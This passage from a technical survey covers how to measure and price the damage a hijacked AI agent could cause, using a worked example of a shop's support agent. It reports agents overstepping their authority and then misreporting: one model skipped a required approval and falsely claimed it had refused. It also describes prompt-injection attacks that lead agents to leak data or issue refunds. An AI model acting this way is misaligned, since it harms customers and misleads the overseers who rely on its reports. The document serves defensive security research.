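Tools raise a further problem because they are themselves programs. Shi and colleagues' undecidability argument was about what an agent will do. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) apply similar reasoning to a tool that an agent wants to add. Like an agent, the tool could simulate an arbitrary program and attempt a forbidden effect only if that program finishes.

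Therefore, no static check of arbitrary tools can be both sound (never passing a tool that could attempt the forbidden effect) and complete (never rejecting a tool that could not). A check can still be right about a particular tool, and many tools are simple enough to judge by reading their code, but any method meant to handle every tool must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer.

In a blast radius estimate, missing a path is much worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm leads someone to investigate a path that does not exist or to remove a harmless permission. If the analysis misses a path, the true damage can exceed the estimate, which is then no longer an upper bound. Practitioners therefore tend to overestimate, and David and colleagues note that a sound analysis is still possible if it accepts false alarms.

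If nobody can read a tool's code, the cautious assumption is that the tool can do anything its credentials and network routes permit. A sandbox that blocks all access its rules don't allow makes this assumption less extreme, because the assessor can analyse those rules instead of the tool. But an estimate that treats everything as reachable doesn't help anyone choose between agents.

### PRISM's tool graph

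PRISM uses a graph to decide which tools an agent should have for each type of task. It assumes that an attacker has already redirected the agent through text in its context, and that the agent can call only the tools its operator has granted. Each point in the graph is a tool. An arrow runs from tool *a* to tool *b* if a field in *a*'s output has the right data type for an input *b* requires, or if text from *a*'s output often reappeared in *b*'s input during recorded runs.

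Let *m* be the set of granted tools, *e* the tool where the attack enters, and *H* the set of high-risk tools. The blast radius is the share of high-risk tools that the attacker can reach by following the arrows:

*BR*(*m*, *e*) = |Reach(*e*, *m*) ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

PRISM treats each granted tool as a possible entry point and calculates the share of high-risk tools an attacker could reach from it. It uses the highest share as the blast radius, because the attacker can choose where to plant malicious text. If there are ten high-risk tools, and an attacker could reach six of them from a web page reader but only one from a calendar, the blast radius is 60%. PRISM then searches for the set of tools with the smallest blast radius that still lets the agent complete enough of its tasks.

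PRISM finds out which tools a task needs by removing tools in a sandbox and measuring how the chance of success changes. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an operations assistant that had 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. One of its regular tasks was to find a failed release in the logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate on this task fell from 93% to 5%. The assistant had used the terminal in 31% of runs, but removing it made no measurable difference because the assistant could read copies of the logs elsewhere. A method that kept every frequently used tool would have kept the terminal. After PRISM's cuts, the only high-risk action an attacker could still take was creating an issue in the bug tracker.

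The main tests covered 325 simulated tasks and 160 tools, with results averaged over four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Method | Tools per role | Task success | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools granted | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| RoleMiner, which infers roles from past calls | 21.4 | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| Progent, with policies written for each type of task | 14.0 | 76.3% | 33.8% |
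| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 15.9% |

Planning against the worst entry point accounts for a good part of the improvement. When Luo and colleagues removed this step, the blast radius rose to 27.3%, while task success barely changed. So two sets of tools can be equally useful and still differ considerably in what an attacker could reach.

Luo and colleagues also compared the graph with what happened in 200 random combinations of granted tools and entry points. The predicted set covered 93.8% of what was reached and contained 0.7 tools too many on average, mostly because two data types matched even though the connection made no sense. All seven misses occurred when the agent passed on a credential in its own words. PRISM's graph therefore generally overestimates but does not give a strict upper bound. In a separate test with 486 injection attacks, the agent carried out at least one high-risk action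 in 58.2% of attacks with all tools granted and in 6.1% with PRISM.

PRISM's definition matches the shop's less closely. In two of the three test collections, read-only tools did not count as high-risk, so *H* would include refund and email but not the customer lookup. Blocking broad filters would not change the score. The arrows can also leave out direct attacks. An attacker who controls every call can have the agent email an address that no other tool supplied, so under the shop's definition every granted tool is reachable, even if no arrow leads to it.

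### Marking harmful combinations

The closure shows what an agent can do, but someone still has to decide which results are harmful. Ravindran and Deochake write these decisions as explicit rules. One sample rule rejects any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. Others cover sequences across several tools, such as reading sensitive data and then contacting an outside server. Their system judged all 20 test scenarios correctly with all the rules, but did substantially worse without them on combinations and on behaviour that departs from a tool's stated purpose. Twenty scenarios are too few to show how the system would handle a combination nobody had anticipated.

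Checking tools pair by pair soon becomes impractical. The coding agent's 143 tools form 10,153 pairs, but its ten classes of effect form only 45, so it is easier to mark combinations by effect. For example, a leak needs something sensitive to read and a way to send it out, whichever tools provide them. Checking pairs can also miss longer chains. Santra and colleagues describe one tool that stores a key in shared memory, another that copies the memory to a log, and a third that uploads the log to a debugging service. No two of these tools can leak the key without the third. An assessor who marks combinations after computing the closure will catch the chain, because the graph then shows that the key can reach the log.

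A list of forbidden combinations covers only those its author thought of. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, imagine an agent that must reply to each email it reads. If the agent leaks a password before replying, it has still followed the rule, which requires only a reply. Barke and Murali suggest permitting a short list of actions and refusing everything else.

The shop should mark the combination of lookup and email. Restricting the lookup tool to the record of the customer whose email the agent is answering would protect records better than restricting the email tool to replies, provided that the server checks who that customer is. With only the email restriction, an attacker could still write to the support address and receive other customers' records in the reply. The shop should also find out whether a refund can carry a free-text message to its recipient. If it can,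 the agent could leak records through the refund tool, so removing email would not be enough to prevent a leak.

### Counting how much the agent could do

A graph shows which effects are possible but not how many times the agent could cause them. To estimate the maximum total effect, the assessor multiplies the permitted call rate by the time available and by the most that one call can affect. The result cannot exceed the total that exists, such as the number of records in the database. An agent allowed 30 refunds a minute could issue 600 in 20 minutes. At the same rate, it could retrieve 600 records if each lookup returned one, as the tool's description states, but the server accepts broad filters, so the agent could retrieve all 40,000.

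These are counts, and converting them into money is a separate step. Stopping the agent sooner would reduce the refunds but might not reduce the leak, since one lookup and one email may be enough to send out every record in the first minute. Limiting the number of emails would not help much either, because a single attachment can hold many records.

The figure for refunds depends on what enforces the limit of 30 a minute. If the limit exists only in the prompt, a hijacked agent can ignore it. Limits in the agent's own software are not always reliable either. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent repositories for loops that could repeat costly actions without an effective limit. Their scanner flagged 74, and manual review confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one project, the loop ended only when the model stopped requesting tool calls. The search does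 not show how many loops the scanner missed.

The developers in such cases had often set a limit, but Hou and colleagues explain that a limit may be too high or cover a different part of the program from the one that repeats. The shop's limit would be safest in the refund system itself, and it should apply to the agent's account as a whole. If each session had its own allowance of 30 refunds a minute, two sessions running at once could issue 1,200 refunds in 20 minutes.

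### Recording the assumptions

A static estimate describes one configuration. Hou and colleagues assume that an agent's code, settings and tools stay fixed once it is deployed, but Barke and Murali warn that an agent may change its own memory, instructions or code while it runs. The record should therefore give the version of everything the assessor examined and say whether the agent can alter any of it. If the agent can edit its own tool settings, the estimate has to include whatever those settings could allow.

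The assessor should also record every part they could not examine and how the estimate treats it, for example "Unknown, assumed able to use all of its credentials." If a part is missing from the record, a later reader will assume it is safe.

Some assumptions are easy to test without attacking the model. Jarmak recommends checking that each boundary blocks a forbidden action and still allows the permitted one. After blocking broad filters, the shop could check that its server refuses a filter that matches two records but still answers a lookup of one customer. Jarmak advises repeating such tests whenever a role, a permission or a tool's connection changes.

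For the current settings, the shop's record could read:

> We assume that the agent has only the three tools listed and no other credentials or routes out. The lookup server accepts any filter. The refund system enforces a limit of 30 refunds a minute across all sessions. The email tool accepts any address and has no limit. We have not checked whether refunds can include text. We also assume that a person stops the agent within 20 minutes of its first harmful action.

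From each sentence, a reviewer can see what to check and which figure depends on it. If the reviewer found that the refund system enforced no limit of its own, 600 refunds would no longer be an upper bound, but the figure of 40,000 records would not change.

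## Putting a value on what the agent can reach

The shop's static estimate of 40,000 records and 600 refunds mixes two units, so it doesn't show whether to fix the lookup tool or limit refunds first. An assessor can compare such effects by rating them on a severity scale or by pricing them. Ratings are quicker and need no cost data, but an assessor can't compare a rating with the price of a safeguard.

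### Severity scales

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Version 4.0 came out in November 2023, according to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. The specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, separates the vulnerable system, which contains the flaw, from subsequent systems, which are harmed as a result. For both, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as High, Low or None, according to Sophos' *Prioritizing patching*. Harm to subsequent systems can include harm to people.

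If an attacker hijacks the shop's agent, the agent is the vulnerable system, and the customer database and refund system are subsequent systems. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises assessors to base the subsequent-system ratings on everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegation and links to other agents. However, these ratings have only three levels, so they lose most of the detail in the shop's counts. For example, a leak of 40,000 records and a leak of 4 million could both be rated High.

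OWASP has its own scoring system for AI agents, called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026, and the security vendor Spektion still gave 0.8 as the current version in the middle of the year. AIVSS takes a flaw's CVSS score and adds an amount for the agent's characteristics:

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation

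uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten characteristics, including autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and the ability to modify itself. The threat value is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation value is 1.00 for weak safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

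In OWASP's main example, an attacker injects instructions into a public-facing agent that can generate and run code inside a company. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4 and the agent has nine of the ten points, so the uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.5, and the final score is 9.9. Scores for milder flaws can rise further. OWASP mentions one that goes from 2.1 to 7.1, an increase that requires an agent with 6.5 points under its formula. In such cases, OWASP sensibly recommends restricting the agent rather than focusing on the flaw.

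AIVSS is less useful for estimating the size of a loss. None of its ten factors measures records or money, and even strong safeguards reduce the score by only a third. OWASP says that limit is provisional and was agreed among the designers. The shop's filter fix would remove 98.5% of the records from the agent's reach, but counting it as a mitigation would lower the score by at most 33%.

OWASP also warns users not to average scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are in the Critical band. But its formula subtracts, multiplies and adds these scores, and that arithmetic makes sense only if the steps are equal.

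### Multiplying and adding ranks

Many companies rate impact and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ranks. The product has no unit, because a rank gives only a position in an order. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but it may be a hundred times worse rather than twice. Two invented harms show how this can mislead:

| Harm | Impact rank | Likelihood rank | Product | Loss if it happens | Chance in a year | Expected loss |
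|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 10 | $1,000,000 | 1% | $10,000 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 12 | $100,000 | 3% | $3,000 |

Multiplying ranks makes B look more urgent, although A's expected loss is more than three times as large. If the company relabelled its top impact rank from 5 to 10, the impacts would stay in the same order, but A's product would rise to 20 and exceed B's. Multiplying dollars by a probability gives an expected loss in dollars, which the company can compare with the cost of a safeguard. A blast radius leaves out likelihood, but the same problem arises if the assessor multiplies ranks for spread, sensitivity and difficulty of recovery.

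Muruaga adds ratings instead. The scores that count against a session's ceiling in *Bounded Agents* come from a formula in its Appendix H:

blast(*r*) = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Scope reflects how many people and systems the resource affects, and irreversibility reflects how much of the harm would remain after the time the organisation allows for recovery. An administrator rates each factor between 0 and 1 and can change the weights. Muruaga gives these illustrative ratings:

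| Resource | Scope | Irreversibility | Sensitivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Shared team document | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| Customer record with personal data | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Sending an external email | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Production database | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

The scores rank these resources in a plausible order, but the differences between scores aren't proportional to the differences in losses. At the shop's price, leaking one record costs $10 and leaking the whole database costs $400,000, yet the database scores only 22% higher. Six calendar entries together use 0.84 of a session's ceiling, which is more than a single external email uses.

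Muruaga suggests basing the ceiling on an analysis of what each type of task could cost the business, then cutting it to 70% of its value each time one agent delegates to another. If the first agent had a ceiling of 1.0, the second would have 0.7, which is too low to read even one customer record. The administrator could get around this by lowering the record's score, and Muruaga's proof that delegation never enlarges the blast radius would still hold. The proof assumes only that scores are the same for every agent and that the ceiling never rises, so it doesn't show that the scores match real damage.

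### Rates, caps and bulk operations

The shop can avoid these problems by pricing each effect. For an action that the agent repeats at a steady rate,

loss = actions per minute × loss per action × containment time in minutes

For the shop's 600 refunds, that comes to $120,000. The formula no longer applies once a cap stops the loss from growing, or if a bulk operation causes the whole loss at once, as an unfiltered lookup does. Exposing the 600 records implied by the lookup tool's description would add $6,000, for a total loss of $126,000. Exposing the 40,000 records the server allows would add $400,000, for a total of $520,000.

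Suppose the shop also considers capping the agent's refunds at $5,000 a day, enforced by the refund system. The agent could reach that cap in 50 seconds. The possible losses by containment time are:

| Settings | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | $406,000 | $460,000 | $520,000 | $760,000 |
| Refund cap only | $405,000 | $405,000 | $405,000 | $405,000 |
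| Filter fixed only | $6,300 | $63,000 | $126,000 | $378,000 |
| Both | $5,300 | $8,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Over 20 minutes, the cap saves $115,000 whether or not the shop fixes the filter. That is 22% of the loss if the filter stays open, leaving $405,000, and 91% if it is fixed, leaving $11,000. Stopping the agent after 10 minutes instead of 20 reduces the loss by 12% under the current settings, or by half if the shop has fixed only the filter.

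These comparisons assume that each leaked record costs $10. Fixing the filter protects 39,400 records, so over 20 minutes it saves more than the cap as long as a leaked record costs more than about $2.92. The shop would need a more precise estimate only if it suspected the true cost was near $3.

A fixed price per record also assumes that the loss is proportional to the number of records. Investigating a leak of 600 records might cost about as much as investigating one of 40,000, in which case $6,000 is too low an estimate for the smaller leak.

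### Harm that cannot be undone

Whether a harm can be reversed affects the value placed on it, but judging reversibility by the tool that caused the harm can be misleading. *No Task Fails Every Time*, which tested agents on simulated business software, distinguishes two kinds of irreversible damage. Damage is "substrate-irreversible" if the available tools cannot undo it, as when an agent deletes a record or sends a notification. It is "governance-irreversible" if restoring the data would not undo the act, as when an agent bypasses an authorisation.

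In one task, an agent had to wait for an advisory board's approval before advancing a change. The tool that advances the change only updates a field, so the study's register of tools lists it as reversible and of medium severity, although skipping the approval is irreversible. The register also lists reassigning a support case as reversible and of low severity, even though the agent might reassign cases it had no authority over.

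The study measures damage by comparing the database before and after each run. Only 5 of its 20 tasks involve fields that hold amounts of money, so someone has to judge how serious the change was in the other 15. The method would also miss the shop's largest loss, which would occur if the agent emailed out every customer record. That would leave the database unchanged, and nobody could recall the copies.

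Severity scales give irreversibility very different weights. Rapid7 (2023) describes a supplemental CVSS rating for recovery, with the values Automatic, User and Irrecoverable, but under FIRST's rules supplemental ratings do not change the score. Irreversibility makes up 40% of Muruaga's default score but is not among OWASP's ten factors. An assessor who relies on any of these scales should record separately which losses are permanent.

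### How insurers measure large losses

Insurers have long estimated the cost of rare, expensive events. Three of their measures are easiest to compare using one invented example. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes for the shop next year. In 96, nothing happens. In three, an attacker takes $120,000 in refunds. In one, an attacker takes the refunds and leaks every record, for a total loss of $520,000.

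| Measure | Definition | Shop's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probable maximum loss | The largest loss an insurer considers plausible from one event, usually assuming that certain safeguards work | $520,000 |
| Value at risk at 95% | The smallest amount that the year's loss has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding | $0 |
| Expected shortfall at 95% | The average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes | $176,000 |

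Value at risk at the 95% level is zero because more than 95 of the 100 years pass without a loss. At 99% it would be $120,000, which still excludes the leak. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value at risk, includes the leak but averages it with milder years.

Probable maximum loss is the closest of the three to a blast radius. Under the definition in the table, the shop's figure is based on a person stopping the agent within 20 minutes. If that safeguard failed and the agent ran for an hour, the loss could reach $760,000. Some insurers instead define probable maximum loss by a probability, for example as the loss they expect an event to exceed once in 250 years.

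### Pricing agent losses

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price one task at a time from the log of the agent's actions, the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance contract. Fixed rules rate each action for irreversibility, blast radius, uncertainty, timing and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. Irreversibility multiplies the other ratings, so an action that only reads data scores zero. The combined score and the customer's details then give a probability of a claim, *p*, and a severity, *S*. The insurer's expected payment is

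*L* = *p* × *v* × (1 − *ρ*) × E[min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*)]

Here *v* is a discount for losses that are hard to attribute to the agent, *ρ* is the share the customer keeps, *D* is the deductible and *C* is the policy limit. E means the average over possible severities. Suppose the shop had a $20,000 deductible, a $250,000 limit and a 10% share, and nobody disputed the cause of the loss. If it lost $520,000, the insurer would pay $225,000 and the shop would bear the other $295,000. If that loss had a 1% probability, the expected payment would be $2,250. The premium adds a margin and a charge for bad outcomes:

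premium = (1 + *θ*) × expected payment + *λ* × expected shortfall at 95%

The insurer chooses *θ* and *λ*. In a simulated portfolio, charging every user of the same product the same rate produced an average pricing error of $17,700 a task, and this method reduced it to $569. Under the flat rate, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task, while some financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. Experts accepted 295 of 300 loss labels the method produced without changes.

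Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no closed claims histories exist yet for AI agents. They generated the simulation's losses from their own documented rules, so the $569 error measures how well the prices fit those rules, not how well they would predict real claims. On 5,000 coding-agent logs, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen bad run above a randomly chosen good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

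The same score can also prevent losses by triggering a review or a sandbox before a risky action. On 1,000 real coding logs, these controls reduced expected shortfall by 72%. But the shop's agent could read all 40,000 records without triggering either one, because reading scores zero. The controls would have to stop the email that followed, and the email's score would have to reflect what was attached.

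In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) prices each action just before it runs. Software outside the model compares the action with a safer alternative, such as drafting a large payment for a person to approve, and charges the added risk to a fixed reserve. If too little of the reserve remains, the software uses the safer alternative or passes the request to a person.

To set the alternative, Chen sorts actions into seven classes: reading, adding data, modifying data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. Overwriting data counts as destroying it if nobody can restore the old value, and as modifying it otherwise. Commitments to outsiders take priority over all the other classes because the operator can't withdraw them on its own.

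This test depends on the technical description of the tool, so skipping the advisory board would count as an ordinary modification. Reading, adding data and making small payments also don't draw on the reserve. If the shop counted payments of up to $200 as small, none of the 600 refunds would draw on it, and only a separate limit would stop them from adding up to $120,000. The emails would count as commitments to outsiders, so they would draw on the reserve or go to a person.

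Chen applied the framework to database changes, refunds, and recorded customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. The reserve needed to let an agent use half of its authority ranged from 289 to 6,457, a 22-fold difference, so a company can't assume that a reserve from one setting will suit another. In a live test on a database, three models caused no losses when the reserve was small. This is unsurprising because a small reserve makes the system refuse most of the actions that could cause losses. The models differed in how many more priced actions they proposed after a refusal.

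Past claims may be a poor basis for these prices. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that agents change too quickly, since the length of the tasks they can complete alone doubles about every four months. A model fitted to old claims would describe less capable agents with fewer permissions. Trout and colleagues recommend basing prices partly on current tests, including deliberate attacks on the system, and on the safeguards in place.

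Trout and colleagues survey the AI insurance market but don't calculate premiums. They cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only a fifth of businesses said their governance of autonomous agents was mature. They nevertheless expect that insurers could offer AI coverage with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if they work together. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that market.

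### Heavy tails and shared failures

Trout and colleagues also believe that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 with the wrongful death cases of 2025. Some of that increase may reflect wider use, because the largest loss tends to grow as incidents accumulate. How fast it grows depends on the tail of the loss distribution, which is how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size increases.

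Analysts often use a Pareto distribution for losses with a heavy tail. Above a minimum loss *m*,

P(loss > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^*α*

The tail index *α* is lower when extreme losses are more common. Among *n* incidents, about one should exceed *x* when *n* × (*m* / *x*)^*α* = 1, so the largest loss is typically around *m* × *n*^(1/*α*). With 100 times more incidents, it is therefore about 10 times larger if the index is 2 and about 100 times larger if the index is 1. For a minimum loss of $1,000:

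| Number of incidents | Typical largest loss, index 2 | Typical largest loss, index 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000,000 |

If the tail index of losses is 1 or below, the mean is infinite, so neither expected loss nor expected shortfall is usable. The average of past losses would tend to keep rising as new extreme losses occurred. Without a body of claims data, nobody can reliably estimate the index for agents. The largest loss so far is also a poor estimate of the maximum possible loss.

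Permissions can cap the losses from an individual agent, even if losses across all companies have a heavy tail. The shop's agent cannot cause more than $520,000 in refunds and leaked records as long as the shop's assumptions hold. An insurer covering thousands of shops still has to worry about many of them losing money at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defective model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers.

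Xu and colleagues show why selling more policies does not remove this risk. Let *q* be the probability of a shared failure in a given year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average loss with a shared failure − average loss without one)²

If *q* is 1% and the average loss is $100,000 with a shared failure and $1,000 without one, the expected loss per policy is $1,990. The standard deviation stays near $9,850 even with a million policies. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for shared failures. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at model providers for now. If the shop's policy had that exclusion and a faulty model update made the agent misbehave, the shop could have to bear the full $520,000.

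## Measuring damage by attacking the agent in a test environment

The shop's $520,000 estimate includes all the damage its settings appear to permit. The settings may not work as documented, and an attacker who has to act through a language model may achieve less, because the model sometimes refuses or makes mistakes. A dynamic estimate accounts for both possibilities. The tester builds a copy of the agent's environment, records its state, attacks the agent, and checks what changed. The tester then classifies each unauthorised change and estimates its cost, resets the copy, and repeats the attack.

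### Building the copy

The test copy should use the same model, prompt, tools and permissions as the live agent, because changing any of them can change the result. *AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in four harnesses, which are the programs that manage a model's tools, permissions and memory. How safely an agent behaved depended on the combination of model and harness, so testing the model alone would not have been enough.

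Each of the 6,560 runs began in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files and session. The credentials and protected data were fake. Substitute services handled web pages, email and messages, and recorded what the agent sent.

The test copy of the shop would need 40,000 invented customers, a refund system that logs payments without making them, and a mail server that stores messages without delivering them. It would need that many customers because a test with 500 could not reveal a leak of 40,000 records. It would also need the real refund limit, or the test would count refunds that the live system would refuse.

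A language model is a poor substitute for an actual test environment, though using a model would save work. In tests by Saban and colleagues, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, correctly predicted the environment's response in only 49.6% of tasks. Models were worst at predicting the side effects that a damage test has to catch.

### Comparing the state before and after

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, the test software loads a fresh database, saves its full contents, lets the agent work, and saves the contents again before deleting the database. A program then matches rows by their identifiers and lists every row that the agent added, removed or changed. Each task comes with a list of permitted changes, and the program counts anything else as damage, so the tester doesn't have to predict how the agent will go wrong.

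The method works only if two fresh copies behave identically. When the study repeated the same actions on five copies, only timestamps differed, so the program ignores them. The check also showed that the database tool returned just the first 100 rows, without warning, unless a query set its own limit. This would have hidden any damage further down. Saving everything, 18 tables with 10,633 rows, took only 0.3 seconds.

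An agent's own account is less reliable. In the task that required an advisory board's approval, Llama 3.3 70B went ahead without that approval in 12 of 16 runs but reported that it had refused, so anyone grading the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe.

Checking whether the agent completed its task can miss damage. The same task produced 58 damaging runs across the released results. In 21 of them, the agent left the status field alone but altered something else, such as a description or a work note, and the benchmark's original checks passed all 21. Zhou and colleagues found unsafe behaviour in 68.0% of their runs, and in 97% of those the agent also did what the user had asked. Their definition of unsafe includes prohibited attempts that had no effect, so the 68.0% figure doesn't measure how often agents caused damage.

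Because a leak leaves the database unchanged, the shop would also have to search the stored outgoing mail for customer records. Even that search can miss leaks through other channels. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested a defence that removed the email tool from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in simulated emails, files and other data. The attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. In one run, however, the agent passed the message to the attacker's address through a calendar invitation, which the benchmark did not count because it checked only for an email.

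To detect leaks, the tester can put a unique made-up code in every customer record and search all data leaving the test environment for those codes. This search would miss records that the agent had encrypted or reworded, so the tester should also examine any unexplained outgoing data.

### Grading what changed

Owiredu-Ashley grades each run by the worst action the agent took:

| Level | Worst outcome of the run |
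|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful action |
| 1 | A harmful attempt that a control blocked |
| 2 | A reversible change affecting only the user |
| 3 | An irreversible change affecting only the user |
| 4 | An effect on another person, an outside address or shared data |
| 5 | New access or privileges for someone |
| 6 | A chain of completed harmful actions that grew more severe |

A defence called spotlighting marks off outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. With GPT-4o mini, spotlighting reduced the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs graded at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three. With about 50 runs in each condition, that increase could easily be chance, but it justifies more testing, which the success rates alone would not have suggested.

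Three language models graded 188 of the runs from written summaries and matched the program's level in 86% to 97% of cases. But they rated every level 6 chain as level 4, because they graded the outgoing message and did not account for the step that made the outcome worse.

The scale ignores quantity. Emailing one customer record to a stranger and emailing 40,000 are both level 4. *No Task Fails Every Time* has the same gap in its severity ratings. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 support cases that it should have left alone, and the run still counted as low severity because reassigning a single case does. A tester who wants to measure blast radius should count the records and refunds involved before assigning a grade.

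*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* tries to capture more of the damage in one number. Its benchmark, DamageFlow, has working test environments for email, documents, code repositories and a registry of tools like those that MCP servers offer. Versions for calendars, customer records and file systems exist only as specifications. The attacks reach the agent in four ways:

- instructions hidden in content it reads
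- malicious tool descriptions
- a malicious tool that takes the place of a legitimate one
- messages passed on by another agent

DamageFlow compares the test environment's state before and after an attack, then combines sensitivity, impact, spread and recovery cost into a Blast Radius Score. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against each of two agents, but the agents' scores differed by a factor of 89.

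Only the paper's abstract is public, and it doesn't give the formula or the weights, so a score 89 times higher doesn't necessarily mean a loss 89 times larger. If both agents faced all 80 scenarios, about 16 attacks succeeded against each, and a few severe ones could account for much of the gap in scores. The pilot still supports the narrower claim that agents with equal attack success rates can cause very different amounts of damage.

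The same paper proposes a defence called BlastGuard, which works out the fewest permissions the user's request needs and tracks which content came from untrusted sources. Before a tool call can change anything, BlastGuard tries it in a dry run and checks it against a policy. It also logs changes so that they can be undone. In the pilot, agents with BlastGuard did less unauthorised damage and completed 87.5% of harmless tasks. BlastGuard also scores the damage that blocked calls would have caused. Testers need this score to distinguish an agent that attempted nothing from one that a control stopped, since both leave the copy unchanged.

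Recoverability is the hardest part of such a score to settle by opinion. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, asked people to choose between plans for repairing harm an agent had caused. On 130 pairs of plans that two people rated independently, agreement was weak (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The tester can avoid relying on such judgements by restoring the copy and recording how long it took and what was still missing.

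### How damage varies between repeats

An agent can behave differently each time it does the same task, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *No Task Fails Every Time* measured how much this affects damage. It tested nine models on 20 office tasks, such as correcting a contract price or cleaning up notifications, in 2,128 runs with no attacker involved. Most models ran six of the tasks 16 times each and the others eight times each.

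The task with the unapproved change caused damage in every model family tested:

| Model | Damaging runs | Total runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 32 | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 32 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 32 | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1 | 16 | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 16 | 6% |

No model caused damage on every run of any task. The kind of damage also varied between runs. In nine runs of a task about service agreements, Mistral Small deleted a record it should have kept. In three runs it altered a record, and in four it did no damage.

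A tester who runs each task once will therefore miss a lot of damage. If a model causes damage on a task at rate *p*, a single run will be clean with probability 1 − *p*. The study held out three models that were not used to design the tasks, and five combinations of these models and tasks caused damage. Their chances of a clean run were 25%, 37.5%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5%, so a single run would miss the problem 57.5% of the time on average. For the models used during development, the average was 80% over 13 combinations. The 57.5% figure is based on only five combinations, and the 80% figure comes from models that helped determine how difficult the tasks were.

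More capable models caused damage on fewer tasks, but a single run was no more likely to reveal the damage they still caused. Llama 3.1 8B caused damage on seven of the 20 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 on one. A tester would miss the damage from Claude Opus 4.6 84% of the time with one run and would need about 18 runs to reduce that chance below 5%.

These rates don't show how often agents cause damage in ordinary use. Most of the tasks were designed so that agents would fail some of the time, because tasks that always or never went wrong would have shown no variation. All the tasks also ran on the same simulated business software.

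### Inserting the harmful call directly

Repeating an attack tests the model and the system around it together, so when the model refuses 300 times, the tester learns little about what would happen if it complied. To take the model's resistance out of the test, Muruaga inserts the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had obeyed.

The test used Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. It paired users' tasks with attacks in 609 combinations and ran each one with and without Muruaga's authorisation rules. Software outside the model enforces these rules by blocking prohibited combinations of actions and checking whether each action fits the task the user declared at the start.

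| Type of harm | Attack success without the rules | Attack success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data or money | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| Account takeover | 87.5% | 0% |
| Reconnaissance | 100% | 0% |
| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Some attacks failed even without the rules because AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if it has its full effect. For example, an agent might email the attacker before reading the data the email was supposed to contain.

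With the rules on, 18 attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was the same kind of action the user had asked for, such as creating a calendar event. The other four deleted files, because no rule prohibited deleting something after reading it.

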